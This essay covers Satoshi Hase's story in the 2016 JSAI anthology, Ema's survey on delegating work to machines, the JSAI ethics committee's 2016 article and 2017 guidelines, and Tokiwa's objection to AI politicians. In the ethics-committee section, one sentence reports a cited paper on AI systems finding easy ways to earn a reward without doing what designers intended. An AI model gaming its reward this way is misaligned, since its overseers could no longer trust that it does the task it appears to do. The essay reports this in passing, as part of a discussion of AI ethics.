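# Satoshi Hase and the 2016 Anthology "Can AI and Humanity Coexist?"

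## The anthology, its makers and its aim

*AIと人類は共存できるか?* ("Can AI and Humanity Coexist?") is a Japanese anthology of science fiction about artificial intelligence, published by Hayakawa in 2016. It contains stories by science fiction writers and commentaries by AI researchers from the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (人工知能学会, JSAI), the country's learned society for the field, which produced the book. Satoshi Hase contributed a story about AI in government work, titled "仕事がいつまで経っても終わらない件" (literally "on the matter of work that never ends, however long it takes").

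Hase was born in Osaka in 1974 and studied at Kansai University. According to a short biography on the site Musekai, he writes science fiction and young adult novels as well as scripts for manga and anime, and won the 2015 Nihon SF Grand Prize for the story collection *My Humanity*. He is also a member of JSAI, according to the biography, and works part-time in a laboratory that studies AI and natural language.

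Hase's best-known book is *Beatless*, a novel that ran in the magazine *Newtype* from 2011 to 2012, came out as a book in October 2012 and became a 24-episode television anime in 2018. It is set in 2105, when humanlike robots called hIEs work as public and private servants. Arato Endo, a high school student, treats them as equals. When an hIE attacks him in the street, another, named Lacia, offers to save his life if he will become her owner and take full responsibility for whatever she does. He reluctantly agrees, and Lacia warns him that she, like every hIE, has no soul.

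Researchers were interested in the bargain over ownership. In *想像力のアップデート* ("Updating the Imagination"), the final report of a later research project in which Hase took part, Hirotaka Osawa (大澤) describes a discussion of the novel at the convention HAL-CON. The speakers held that the AI in postwar works such as *Astro Boy* is a device for bringing unfamiliar values into human society, much like a visitor from another planet. *Beatless*, by contrast, deals in part with who owns an AI, which Osawa calls a pressing policy question.

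### JSAI, Hayakawa and the book

JSAI turned thirty in 2016. The society marked the anniversary in July with a special issue of its journal, *Artificial Intelligence* Vol. 31 No. 4, with essays by successive presidents of the society. The new president, Seiji Yamada, contributed a greeting titled "What Should We Leave for the AI Boom". By then the society was dealing with public questions as well as technical ones, and Hase sat on its ethics committee.

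Hayakawa publishes *S-F Magazine*, a well-known Japanese science fiction periodical, and brought out a novel by Hase in 2009. It also publishes non-fiction about AI, including a 2017 Japanese edition of a book by Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a critic of the idea of a technological singularity. Osawa records that after the anthology, JSAI and Hayakawa planned another joint project, on AI and mystery fiction, but dropped it, partly because of the pandemic.

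The book's editor, its full list of stories and which researcher was paired with which writer are unconfirmed. It is also unconfirmed whether the researchers advised the writers before they began or saw only the finished stories. A researcher who helped plan a story's technology would partly be explaining their own advice, so their commentary would be less independent than one by a researcher who saw only the finished story.

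Fiction had been used this way before. Microsoft commissioned short stories based on the technology in its research laboratories and published them in a free anthology, *Future Visions*. Osawa says its purpose was to convey what the laboratories did. The Hayakawa book adds writing by researchers, so a reader who doubts the technology in a story can read an account by someone who works on it.

The makers' own stated aim for the book is also unconfirmed, though its title echoes the official language of the time. Arisa Ema, in *Relationships between humans and machines*, a paper for JSAI's 2016 conference, notes that the Japanese cabinet adopted a new science and technology plan in January 2016. The plan promoted the coexistence of people with robots and AI as a way to a "super smart society", and called for researchers, citizens, the media, industry and policy makers to discuss the matter together.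 The anthology's title presents coexistence as a question rather than a goal, but the shared year and vocabulary are thin evidence that the book was a reply to the plan.

### Fiction in the society's journal

JSAI printed some science fiction in its own journal, without needing a commercial publisher. Osawa later edited an English collection of eight of these stories, *Intelligence, Artificial and Human* (2019), which the AI x SF Project published. Sara L. Uckelman received a copy from Osawa at that year's World Science Fiction Convention and reviewed the collection, then each story separately.

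| Author | English title | Translator |
|---|---|---|
| Taiyo Fujii | "Prayer" | Kamil Spychalski |
| Motoko Arai | "The Clearing Robot" | Rachel Lam |
| Kei Zushi | "Downgrading" | Tony McNicol |
| Jyouji Hayashi | "Concession" | Daniel Huddleston |
| Fumio Takano | "Barcarolle" | Sharni Wilson |
| Tadashi Ohta | "My Six Months With Taku" | Angelo Wong |
| Yusuke Miyauchi | "Night Flight" | Mark Gibeau |
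| Hiroyuki Morioka | "Fill the Heavens!" | Simon Varnam |

The stories are about five pages each. Their writers' backgrounds range from software development and electrical engineering to sociology and the arts, and some, such as Arai and Zushi, were already well known in Japan. Uckelman found the stories playful about their science and liked how many of them showed a desirable future. In a review of "Fill the Heavens!", Uckelman describes Morioka's contribution as a curious take on the familiar idea of people being digitized and uploaded to the cloud, with a strong Buddhist foundation and enough Sanskrit that a reader may need a dictionary.

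The members of the technical society were already used to finding short fiction among their papers, so the anthology looks more like a move to a larger public than a sudden experiment. A book from Hayakawa could reach people who don't read academic journals. Hase is not among the eight authors, but he sat on JSAI's ethics committee with Fujii, who is one of them.

### Ema's questionnaire

There is some evidence from the same months on whether science fiction writers think about AI differently from the people who build it. Ema, then at the University of Tokyo, ran a survey with a research group called AIR (Acceptable Intelligence with Responsibility) and RISTEX, the arm of the Japan Science and Technology Agency that funds research on technology and society. The conference paper reports one part of the survey.

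Ema objected that many earlier surveys had defined AI as a machine equal or superior to a human being. No such machine existed, so their questions turned to what would be possible in twenty or thirty years and whether machines ought to replace people. Ema considered this technologically deterministic, meaning that it treated technology as something that arrives by itself and overlooked how society shapes it. The new questionnaire therefore concerned how machines would take over work rather than when.

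The survey also avoided the words "artificial intelligence" and instead asked about "intelligent machines and systems", defined as services that detect a person's condition or wishes and act before the person asks. Examples included self-driving cars, automated medical checks, and phone services that manage a diary and advise on decisions. Most earlier surveys had covered only experts and the general public. Ema added creative writers because, according to the paper, science fiction and anime influence how a society adopts technology.

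The online survey had two rounds. The first ran from 1 to 7 December 2015. Ema's team recruited people through the mailing lists of academic societies and of the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan (日本SF作家クラブ), Facebook groups, and leaflets at a symposium. Of the 822 people who replied, Ema could place 801 in a professional group. A survey company supplied another 500 members of the public, half men and half women, spread about evenly from their twenties to their sixties. The second round, from 1 to 14 February 2016, added 500 people from the company's panel, chosen by occupation.

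| Group | People | Men (%) | Graduate school (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 110 | 88 | 90 |
| Humanities and social science scholars | 112 | 77 | 82 |
| Policy makers and research funders | 79 | 86 | 82 |
| Creative writers and editors ("SF") | 45 | 78 | 24 |
| Other scientists, engineers and medical researchers | 455 | 91 | 93 |
| General public | 500 | 50 | 6 |
| AI researchers in private companies | 150 | 94 | 8 |
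| Legal professions | 150 | 85 | 12 |
| Civil servants and think-tank staff | 100 | 94 | 12 |
| Media | 50 | 56 | 2 |
| Religious professions | 50 | 90 | 18 |

Each person considered eight fields of life as they might stand in 2025: driving, childcare, care of the elderly, life choices such as jobs and marriage, health management, creative work, disaster prevention and military activity. For each field there were four possible divisions of labour, plus "don't know":

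1. people do it alone;
2. people lead and make use of machines;
3. machines do it while people supervise;
4. machines do nearly all of it.

Answers differed by group in all eight fields. If profession made no difference, the probability of seeing differences that large would be below 0.0001 in six fields, 0.0016 for care of the elderly and 0.0060 for military activity. The public chose "people alone" more often than the other groups in every field. The creative group tended to choose the opposite end of the scale, and Ema concluded that they were more willing than the AI researchers to hand judgement and activity over to machines. Most of the remaining professions fell between the researchers and the public, and Ema hoped that they might act as a bridge.

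Driving divided people most. About one in ten members of the public would leave it to machines alone, against about four in ten of both the AI researchers and the creative group. (This sits awkwardly with another sentence of the paper, which excepts driving from the fields where AI researchers favoured full delegation.)

Respondents were fairly willing to leave driving, disaster prevention and military work to machines, saying that machines would make fewer mistakes or deserve more trust. Some who wanted only people to do this work gave the same reasons, believing people to be more reliable. For life choices and creative work, the usual reason was that people ought to do these things themselves rather than leave them to a machine. Ema observes that the public seemed more open to machines where a whole society has to agree on their use than where each person decides for themselves.

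The finding about writers rests on an "SF" group of only 45 people, which included those who make or edit articles, music and film as well as novels. The groups also differed in education and sex. Nine in ten of the AI researchers had been to graduate school and about nine in ten were men, while 6 percent of the public sample had been to graduate school and half were women. Comparing the groups directly therefore cannot separate the effect of a job from that of education or sex. JSAI's mailing list reached about 4,300 people, of whom only 64 answered, so those who replied may have had an unusual interest in the subject.

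Ema and eleven co-authors, including Osawa, published the survey twice more that year. One paper appeared in a Japanese journal of information management (Ema, Akiya and colleagues, 2016). *Future Relations between Humans and Artificial Intelligence* (Ema, Akiya and colleagues, 2016) explained to English readers that the survey was based on the view that AI needs "responsible research and innovation", with the public and other affected groups involved from an early stage. According to the conference paper, conversations and joint work between science fiction writers and AI researchers had become more common in recent years, and the writers' imagination might greatly influence technology. Its acknowledgements list Hase as one of five people who circulated the questionnaire on mailing lists.

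## Hase's story of AI in government work, and the researcher's commentary

The plot of Hase's story is unconfirmed, as are his remarks on it and the accompanying commentary's author and argument. There is better evidence about the anthology and about what Japanese ministries wanted from AI at the time.

Japan's National Diet Library lists *AIと人類は共存できるか?* as a 430-page volume edited by JSAI and published in November 2016 for the society's thirtieth anniversary. According to a summary in the catalogue, the stories were new and took five approaches to a society full of AI, including ethics, politics and the arts. Politics is the obvious category for a story about government, but Fujii's contribution, "第二内戦" ("The Second Civil War"), would fit there too.

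The same summary describes the writers' imagination and the researchers' latest knowledge as crossing swords, which suggests that the commentators were free to disagree with the stories. Not all of them were engineers. Ema, who wrote the essay listed after the opening story, studies AI's place in society and ran the questionnaire on machines and work. A commentary in this book could therefore be about what people want from AI as much as what is technically possible.

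Hase's title, "仕事がいつまで経っても終わらない件", reads like the subject line of an office email. Japanese office workers often end subject lines with its last character, 件 (*ken*), which means "matter". The long, jokey titles of Japanese light novels often end the same way, so Hase may have meant it to be funny. The title describes work that never ends, whereas people usually buy office technology hoping to finish work sooner.

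### Answers for parliament

Around the time the anthology appeared, Japan's economy ministry was about to try using AI to prepare written answers for ministers to use in parliament and in cabinet meetings. Mark Pack, a British political blogger, quotes The Guardian's report of the plan in *Will Parliamentary Questions start being answered by artificial intelligence?* Officials worked late into the night preparing these answers, and the ministry hoped that AI would shorten their hours. The Jiji news agency reported that other parts of government might adopt the system if the trial went well.

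The AI would help officials prepare ministers' answers, not write policy. If a question concerned energy saving, for instance, the system would give officials the relevant data and a list of debating points, based on past answers to similar questions. The officials would then draft the minister's answer.

How much time this could save depends on how officials spend their hours. Besides searching old answers, someone has to decide whether last year's answer still holds and whether the minister can defend it under further questioning. Members of parliament also control how many questions the ministry receives. If answers took less work to prepare, members might ask for more answers or more detail, and the officials would be no better off. Officials also need the most help with new subjects, where a system that works from past answers is least useful.

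The outcome of the trial is unconfirmed, as is which AI systems the ministries use in 2025 and 2026, but political ambition has grown. In Gakusei Shinbun's interview *Masaaki Taira, Member of the House of Representatives* (2025), the digital minister calls for Japan to overcome its "analog" limitations and become the most AI-friendly country in the world. Taira was also responsible for administrative reform and the civil service system, so the same minister oversaw the government's technology and the working lives of its officials.

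### Would there be less work?

In its own 2016 forecasts, the government expected AI to create work as well as reduce it. The recruitment company Mynavi summarises several of these forecasts in *SFの想像力を通して描く労働・雇用の未来* (2023) ("The Future of Work and Employment, Drawn Through the Imagination of SF"). In a white paper, the communications ministry expected AI to cut the number of tasks in the occupations that adopted it, but also to create tasks in introducing and spreading AI and in new kinds of work that AI would make possible. The ministry hoped that the new tasks would outnumber those lost.

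Introducing AI is awkward for a government office because someone has to make old files usable, check the system's output and teach colleagues how to use it. The white paper presents these tasks as good news because they keep people employed. An official who already works late may see them as extra work. Hase's title would suit that complaint, whatever happens in the story.

A labour ministry panel, also reporting in 2016, considered how people would work in 2035. It expected AI to take over routine tasks where a few mistakes are acceptable, in fields including finance, law and personnel, and to assist people with the rest. People would still handle supervision, exceptional cases and value judgments. An answer to parliament is often routine, but a mistake in one can embarrass a minister or commit the government to something it did not intend. By the panel's test, AI should help with the draft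 and a person should take responsibility for it, which is roughly how the economy ministry divided the work.

Forecasts of how much work will be left also depend on whether the forecasters count jobs or tasks. According to Mynavi, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47 percent of American workers were in jobs with at least a 70 percent risk of automation within ten to twenty years. ZEW, a German research institute, broke each job into its tasks and arrived at 9 percent. It pointed out that no machine had yet replaced a person completely, and expected machines and people to specialise in different tasks. Both estimates predate large language models, so the percentages are a poor guide to the present. The distinction between jobs and tasks still matters, because an official who no longer has to search the archive can still have a full day's work.

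Hase returned to AI and employment in "向かい風ありて" ("There Is a Headwind"), published in 2021 in a business book on thinking with science fiction. In the Japan of this story, nearly everyone has a support AI that has learned their character and habits. When an employee is on maternity leave, a copy of her AI does her work at the office. The AI can also look after a relative by connecting to a care robot. Machines now do some jobs, but people fit the remaining ones around childbirth and caring for their families, and some start businesses with new technology.

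Mynavi compared Hase's story with five others about AI and work, sorting all six by whether machines replace human labour or support it, and whether people fear for their livelihoods. Machines do most of the work in the other five stories, with people living comfortably in three and insecurely in two. Hase's story is the only one in which people still work, with help from AI, and don't fear for their livelihoods.

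That may be a little generous to Hase's imagined Japan. The state pays everyone a basic income, but it is too small to live on or raise a child on, so most people presumably work because they have to. The comparison also uses only a small set of stories, which Mynavi found by typing phrases such as "AI, labour, SF" into a search engine. And a story from 2021 can't stand in for one from 2016. Still, it separates having a job from doing the tasks, which arguments about automation often conflate, since the woman on leave keeps her job while a machine does the work.

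### Tokiwa's objection

While the economy ministry wanted help with paperwork, other people hoped that AI would improve political decisions. In 2014 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel began work on ROBAMA (from "Robot" and "Obama"), a system meant to make rational political judgements from all the available information. Human politicians are self-interested and often ill-informed, and Goertzel thought a machine could make government fairer and free of corruption. The plan was to complete ROBAMA by 2025 as a general AI, one able to perform well in any field.

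Masanori Tokiwa, then a doctoral student at Osaka University, examined this hope in *"More than Human" and "Human Condition"* (2018). Tokiwa draws on the philosopher Hannah Arendt to explain what it means that people want machines to govern, without predicting that machines will.

In *The Human Condition* (1958), Arendt divided human activity into labour, work and action. Labour is what people must do to live. Work makes things, which people value for their usefulness. Action is what people do with one another through speech, when they show who they are and become part of a story that others can tell. She considered action, which includes politics, the noblest of the three.

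Tokiwa's case starts from this idea of action. People with different values make a society through the negotiation that comes before a political decision, as they argue, give way and find out where they stand. The decision is only the output. If a machine supplies it directly, it may be sensible, but the negotiation no longer has a point. People then lose their chance to become part of the society's life, and the differences between them stop mattering.

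Tokiwa also sees AI politicians as reversing the purpose of institutions. In this account, European political thinkers assumed that rulers were fallible and designed institutions to restrain them. Presidents replaced hereditary kings, and a second chamber checked the first. (Tokiwa contrasts this with a Chinese tradition of looking for the best possible ruler, but admits that the comparison is crude.) With an AI politician, the machine would make the decisions, and people would serve as an emergency stop button whose presence makes the procedure legitimate.

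The objection also applies to AI that only gives advice. Tokiwa uses the philosopher Masaya Chiba's term "evidentialism" for the habit of demanding evidence for everything, even to excess. In a culture like that, it is hard to argue with a recommendation based on more data than any person could read, so a minister who is formally free to ignore it may still have no argument against it.

Engineers have two familiar safeguards for such cases, a veto, like a driver's ability to take over from a partly self-driving car, and a fail-safe that limits the harm when a machine goes wrong. Tokiwa finds both too weak for politics, because a veto only lets people say "I don't want that", and citizens also need to be able to say "that's wrong" and give reasons. Tokiwa therefore argues that parliament should be designed as a place for arguing about justice and equality. If members discuss only technical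 questions, Tokiwa suggests, it becomes hard to explain why a country needs politicians as well as officials.

The economist Tomohiro Inoue had drawn a much more optimistic conclusion from Arendt, that if AI takes over labour, people will have more time for action. Tokiwa replies that this repeats a mistake Arendt warned against, that of thinking people can make a good society the way they make a table. Politics is uncertain because many people take part and none of them controls the result. A technology that removed this uncertainty could remove action as well as labour.

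Arendt's remedy for the uncertainty was to make promises and to forgive. People cannot foresee where their actions will lead, so they bind themselves with promises, and others forgive them when things turn out badly. Tokiwa would like elections to work more like this. Voters now tend to grade candidates on their past performance, and a system of promise and forgiveness might get citizens and politicians talking about manifestos instead. The paper does not resolve how voters would forgive a broken promise without excusing a dishonest one.

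Tokiwa is not against the technology. He rejects a choice between total dependence on AI and refusing it, and points out that people run out of control at least as easily as machines do. The paper's argument is strongest against something like ROBAMA and weaker against the economy ministry's trial, in which officials could look up the past answers behind a suggestion and check whether they applied. Even without AI, a minister who reads out a text that officials wrote the night before is hardly engaged in Arendt's kind of action. If AI writes the first draft, the loss is mainly inside the ministry, where officials might stop arguing over what the answer ought to be because they already have a serviceable one.

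Conservative thinkers offer a different reason for caution. In *AI in Politics*, the public policy consultant Kudo (2019) notes that Edmund Burke and Michael Oakeshott valued the wisdom that earlier generations gained by trial and error, much of which nobody can put into words or formulas. An archive of parliamentary answers holds only what ministers were prepared to say in public, while an experienced official may also remember why the ministry avoided a certain phrase or which promise it regretted. Better records could address some of this concern but not Tokiwa's, which is that a machine would leave people with nothing to negotiate even if it knew everything the officials knew.

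Whether Hase's story supports Tokiwa depends on what the endless work in it consists of, and the title fits two different answers. If the work is persuading people and settling their disagreements, it never ends because politics never ends, and the story supports Tokiwa. If it is the drudgery of keeping an AI system supplied and corrected, the story is closer to a complaint about bad office technology. Arendt would have called this drudgery labour, which has to be done again every day, as distinct from work, which ends once the thing is made.

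## Hase's other work with AI researchers, and objections to using fiction this way

Hase worked with JSAI on ethics before and after the anthology, and from 2018 he helped run a publicly funded project on AI in fiction. He was part of a group in both cases, and the surviving documents show what the groups produced much more clearly than what he contributed.

### The ethics committee

JSAI set up its ethics committee in 2014. *人工知能学会倫理委員会とは* ("What Is the JSAI Ethics Committee?"), a short set of slides, lists nine members. Six were academics: Yutaka Matsuo (the chair), Koichi Hori and Ema from the University of Tokyo, Toyoaki Nishida from Kyoto University, Hiromitsu Hattori from Ritsumeikan University and Hideaki Takeda from the National Institute of Informatics. The other three were the business consultant Makoto Shiono, the science writer Katsue Nagakura and Hase.

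The members wanted to explain AI's effects on society, good and bad, and discuss them with the public. They expected this to be hard, because people disagreed about what AI is, let alone how quickly it would improve. They also felt some urgency because AI was in fashion. They feared that somebody outside the field would publish "three laws of AI" without thinking them through, and that the debate would be used for politics or marketing. They decided to start more narrowly, by writing a code of ethics for researchers and asking people what they thought of it.

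The idea of three laws comes from Isaac Asimov's science fiction, in which robots must not harm people, must obey them and must protect themselves, in that order of priority. Many of his stories are about how the laws go wrong.

The committee wrote its draft code, dated 6 June 2016, for a public debate at JSAI's annual conference. Its ten articles cover matters such as fairness, privacy and honesty about a system's limits. Under the draft, researchers must check the results of their work and warn the public of possible dangers. By the end of the month, JSAI had published replies to comments from the audience.

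### What the committee thought in 2016

That September, two months before the anthology, all nine members published *人工知能と倫理* ("Artificial Intelligence and Ethics") in the society's journal. Matsuo, Nishida, Hori and colleagues (2016) explain in a footnote that it sets out views on which the committee had largely agreed. As a member, Hase is a co-author of the whole article, but no single passage can be credited to him.

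The article begins with the risks of AI itself. The committee attributed many people's fear of AI largely to Hollywood films such as *The Terminator*. Most of the experts on the committee doubted that AI itself was dangerous, because nobody in 2016 had a workable method for building a machine that could improve itself. They quoted Andrew Ng, then at Baidu, who compared fearing AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. They also listed Yoshua Bengio among the researchers who were tired of the subject. Bengio has since become one of the best-known scientists warning about the dangers of AI, so this part of the article is out of date.

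The committee acknowledged that experts had misjudged technology before. It gave more weight to a paper by Google researchers about AI accidents, which can happen when designers give a system the wrong goal or when the system finds an easy way to earn its reward without doing what they wanted.

The committee thought people were a more immediate danger than machines. Its members worried especially about conversational software, because people readily become attached to anything that talks to them. A company that understood a customer well enough could sell that person almost anything. They cited a television report about a Chinese man who had fallen in love with the chatbot Xiaoice and could not stop using it. *Beatless* centres on a similar attachment, though the article doesn't mention the novel.

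Matsuo and colleagues then describe the committee's discussion of whether AI might one day have a legal status of its own, as companies do. The committee called such an entity an "artificial person" (人工人) and imagined self-driving systems competing over safety as companies compete over profit. Its members also wondered whether people need a right to have small offences overlooked once street cameras can detect every minor traffic violation.

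The article becomes openly speculative towards the end. The committee suggested that if machines could measure how hard each person works, a state could share out wealth according to effort and stop people from living off the work of others. That might make an ideal socialist country possible. The committee then asked whether this was too optimistic a tale. There is no evidence that the novelist in the group wrote this passage.

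The article ends with Asimov's laws. The committee had long wanted something as simple for AI, but concluded that there were too many different issues for such simple laws to cover. It therefore objected to hasty laws because of their quality as well as who wrote them.

### The guidelines of 2017

JSAI's board approved the guidelines, *人工知能学会 倫理指針* ("JSAI Ethical Guidelines"), in February 2017. They have nine articles and differ from the draft in several ways.

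| Subject | Draft code, June 2016 | Guidelines, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | All AI researchers and developers, who pledge to obey | JSAI members, who try to follow the guidelines |
| Threats to human safety | Researchers must remove them | Members try to remove them |
| The public | Researchers enlighten people and correct mistaken beliefs | Members keep up a dialogue with society and learn from it |
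| Laws that do not fit the technology | Researchers answer for what they do if they judge a law to be out of step | No provision |
| Misuse of AI | Researchers demand an explanation and stop the misuse if there is no good one | Members try to prevent it |
| AI's own conduct | No separate article, though systems containing AI must respect privacy | Article 9 |

The guidelines are less demanding of researchers than the draft, often replacing "must" with "try to", while giving the public a larger role. Under the draft, researchers were to treat people without expert knowledge with respect and imagination, but experts were still expected to do the explaining. The guidelines call for members to listen to society's many voices and learn from them with humility.

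Under Article 9, an AI must be able to follow the guidelines as a JSAI member would before it can become a member of society, or something close to one. This condition is for a future AI, and the software of 2017 did not have to meet it. The committee had earlier talked of an "artificial person", which may explain why it wanted this condition, but the guidelines do not define membership of society or specify who would decide when an AI had qualified.

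Applying the other eight articles to a machine is also odd, because they are about the professional duties of people who design and run AI. An AI can respect privacy, but it is harder to say what protecting whistleblowers would mean for a translation program. Article 9 makes most sense for an AI that does AI research, since that AI would be doing the members' job.

The committee discussed the guidelines in public on 24 May 2017, at JSAI's next annual conference, with Hase on the panel. About half of the audience came from outside the society, according to JSAI's detailed account (2017). Ema opened by separating three subjects that people often run together:

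- the ethics of researchers, which covers misconduct and responsibility in any science;
- AI ethics, meaning how people should develop and govern AI and what it does to society;
- ethical AI, meaning machines that themselves behave morally.

Ema placed the JSAI guidelines mainly in the first group. Two international documents of the time, from the engineering association IEEE and the Future of Life Institute, dealt more broadly with the second group. Article 9 belongs to the third group, so it is unusual in what is otherwise a professional code.

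Osawa writes that Hase and Fujii took part in drafting the committee's ethical standards, though Fujii does not appear among the nine members of 2016. The best clue to what Hase cared about is the short biography printed with the 2016 article. According to the biography, an event in 2014 led him to think about what happens when AI enters society and affects even people who do not want society to change. The later instruction to listen to society's many voices fits that concern, but it could just as easily have come from the public comments.

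JSAI issued recommendations for its fortieth anniversary on 13 June 2026. Their content is unconfirmed, including whether they keep the idea behind Article 9. Another anniversary text, president Yoichi Motomura's inaugural address *Toward the Next Decade*, gives some sense of how the society's position had changed. Motomura writes of the "democratization of AI", meaning that anyone can now use the technology, not just a few experts. The 2017 guidelines apply only to JSAI's members, so they have less reach now that most people using AI have never belonged to a learned society.

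### The design fiction project

The second collaboration ran from October 2018 to March 2022, with funding from RISTEX, which had also supported Ema's survey. Its subject was design fiction, stories or images made to examine how a future technology might enter society. Osawa, then at the University of Tsukuba, led a team of six that included Hase as a director of the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan.

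Half of the project studied existing fiction, and the other half was meant to produce new work. Hase led the second half with Youichiro Miyake, a specialist in AI for games, and was responsible for commissioning stories through the writers' association. Osawa compared the method to testing an interface with a scenario. The plan was to let people without expert knowledge assess how a technology would affect them, since someone who cannot judge it in the abstract may be able to do so after following a character who lives with it.

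Hase also worked with Osawa on "SFの射程距離" ("The Range of SF"), a series of interviews in Hayakawa's *S-F Magazine* in which ten researchers talked about how science fiction had influenced them. They included Ken Sakamura, a computer scientist; Etsuko Harada, a psychologist; and Kanako Yasue of the Japanese space agency. Some of the headlines suggest that the influence was less direct than copying gadgets. Hitoshi Matsubara, an AI researcher, read science fiction to think about what the self is, while Takashi Ikegami, who studies artificial life, wanted to see things that no story could describe. The interviews are limited evidence, since people who agree to discuss science fiction in a science fiction magazine probably like it, and one of the ten, Miyake, was a member of the project.

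The analysis of fictional AIs was more systematic. The team scored 115 of them on a list of questions. It had made the scoring more detailed after audiences at two conventions in 2019 commented on it. The team then used cluster analysis to group characters with similar scores, and principal component analysis to look for a few underlying scales that account for most of the differences between them.

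The clusters represented four types of AI: humanlike, machinelike, assistive and infrastructural. The main scales were intelligence and humanness. Osawa, Hase and three other members published the results in the *International Journal of Social Robotics*, hoping to show developers how fictional robots differ from real ones.

The two scales are useful because public discussion often treats them as one, as if a more intelligent machine must also be more like a person. However, the team chose the 115 AIs for their distinctive relationships with people, so we cannot infer from them how common each of the four types is in science fiction. The team also planned to compare cultures using an English version of the survey, but the pandemic and a delay in publishing the paper pushed most of that work past the end of the project.

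Hase's part of the project changed the most. SF prototyping, in which workshop participants write science fiction to explore possible futures for a technology or an organisation, replaced the planned stories. The team combined its own workshop method with one from Ruth Wylie at Arizona State University and tested the combined method online with new recruits at the Mitsubishi Research Institute, a think tank. Universities then taught the method, the agriculture ministry's council on food technology used it, and Hayakawa published a book about it in 2021. Hase's "There Is a Headwind" apparently appears in a second business book from that year, which project member Dohjin Miyamoto co-wrote.

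Osawa considers this the project's largest contribution to society. His evidence mostly shows how widely the method spread through books, lectures and courses, and he gives no figures on whether the recruits had better ideas afterwards. The project's original aim was for ordinary people to assess technology, but its final report names entrepreneurs and company employees as the beneficiaries of this part.

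The same part of the project included a plan with JSAI and Hayakawa for AI and mystery fiction, which was abandoned. It would have been the obvious successor to the anthology, and without it, workshops were the main result. The pandemic also stopped Hase from presenting the project at Utopiales, a large science fiction festival in France.

### Objections

Osawa had begun the project with a complaint about engineers. He argues that when they use science fiction in their work, they tend to praise whatever serves their own interests and ignore the story's logic and the society in which its author wrote. In some works, the social problem behind the machine matters more than the machine, and an engineer who only wants to build the machine overlooks that problem.

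He tried to remedy this by bringing in people who study stories, such as critics, translators and humanities scholars. This worked better for the research than for the workshops. A company that commissions a story about its own future is also likely to prefer one that serves its interests, so SF prototyping can reintroduce the original problem. Microsoft's *Future Visions* has the same weakness, since the company supplied both the technology and the money.

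The 2016 anthology is less exposed to this. JSAI is a learned society with no product to sell, and the library catalogue describes writers and researchers as crossing swords, which does not suggest one-sided praise. But pairing each story with an AI researcher still favours questions about AI. A literary critic might have asked why the author chose a particular narrator or how earlier stories influenced this one, but the format does not require a researcher to ask such questions.

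Ganascia's objection, as Osawa reports it, is about the singularity, a predicted point after which technological change becomes extremely fast. Ganascia argues that Ray Kurzweil took the idea uncritically from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, and that the result was hype that played on the public's preconceptions. But an idea is not false because a novelist had it, and Vinge was also a computer scientist who argued for the singularity in an essay as well as in fiction.

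The anthology's format should help here, because a researcher writing straight after a story can tell the reader which parts of it already work and which the author made up. But readers may trust the researcher too much. The ethics committee's confidence in 2016 that self-improving machines were a distant worry came from experts correcting what they saw as a mistake from films. A commentary in the same spirit could have talked readers out of a reasonable fear.

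Jennifer Robertson, an anthropologist who studies robots in Japan, objects to the way engineers use the country's science fiction. According to Osawa, she argues that they adopted its masculine ideals without questioning them, so their pictures of the future confirm old-fashioned ideas. JSAI faced a similar complaint in 2014, when its journal printed a cover drawing of a female robot holding a broom and many people objected that it treated housework as women's work. According to Hattori's biography in the 2016 article, his interest in AI and society began with the public reaction to the cover, which led him and others to start AIR, the group behind Ema's survey.

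Osawa's project partly addressed this through its member Reina Saijo, who wrote about what it means for an artefact to have a gender. The anthology's format has no such safeguard. An AI researcher can tell readers whether anyone could build a robot maid, but may not ask why the maid is female, especially in a field made up mostly of men. It is unconfirmed whether Hase's story has this problem, but the question applies to *Beatless*, in which Arato owns a female robot.

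In a review of *AI 2041* (2021), the critic Gary K. Wolfe questioned the pairing of fiction with factual essays. The book alternates ten stories by Chen Qiufan with essays by Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China. Wolfe's objection applies to the anthology more directly than the others do, because the two books have the same basic design.

Pairing stories with essays has some advantages. If an essay explains the technology, the fiction writer does not have to explain it through dialogue, and readers who dislike the essays can skip them. The anthology also has several writers and commentators, so no single person's forecast shapes the whole book the way Lee's does in *AI 2041*.

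Even so, an essay placed after a story affects how people remember the story. It may come to seem like an illustration of the essay, and readers may judge it by whether its predictions are sound. An expert's account of office automation, printed right after Hase's story, would encourage readers to settle on one explanation of why the work never ends, even if Hase meant to leave them wondering.
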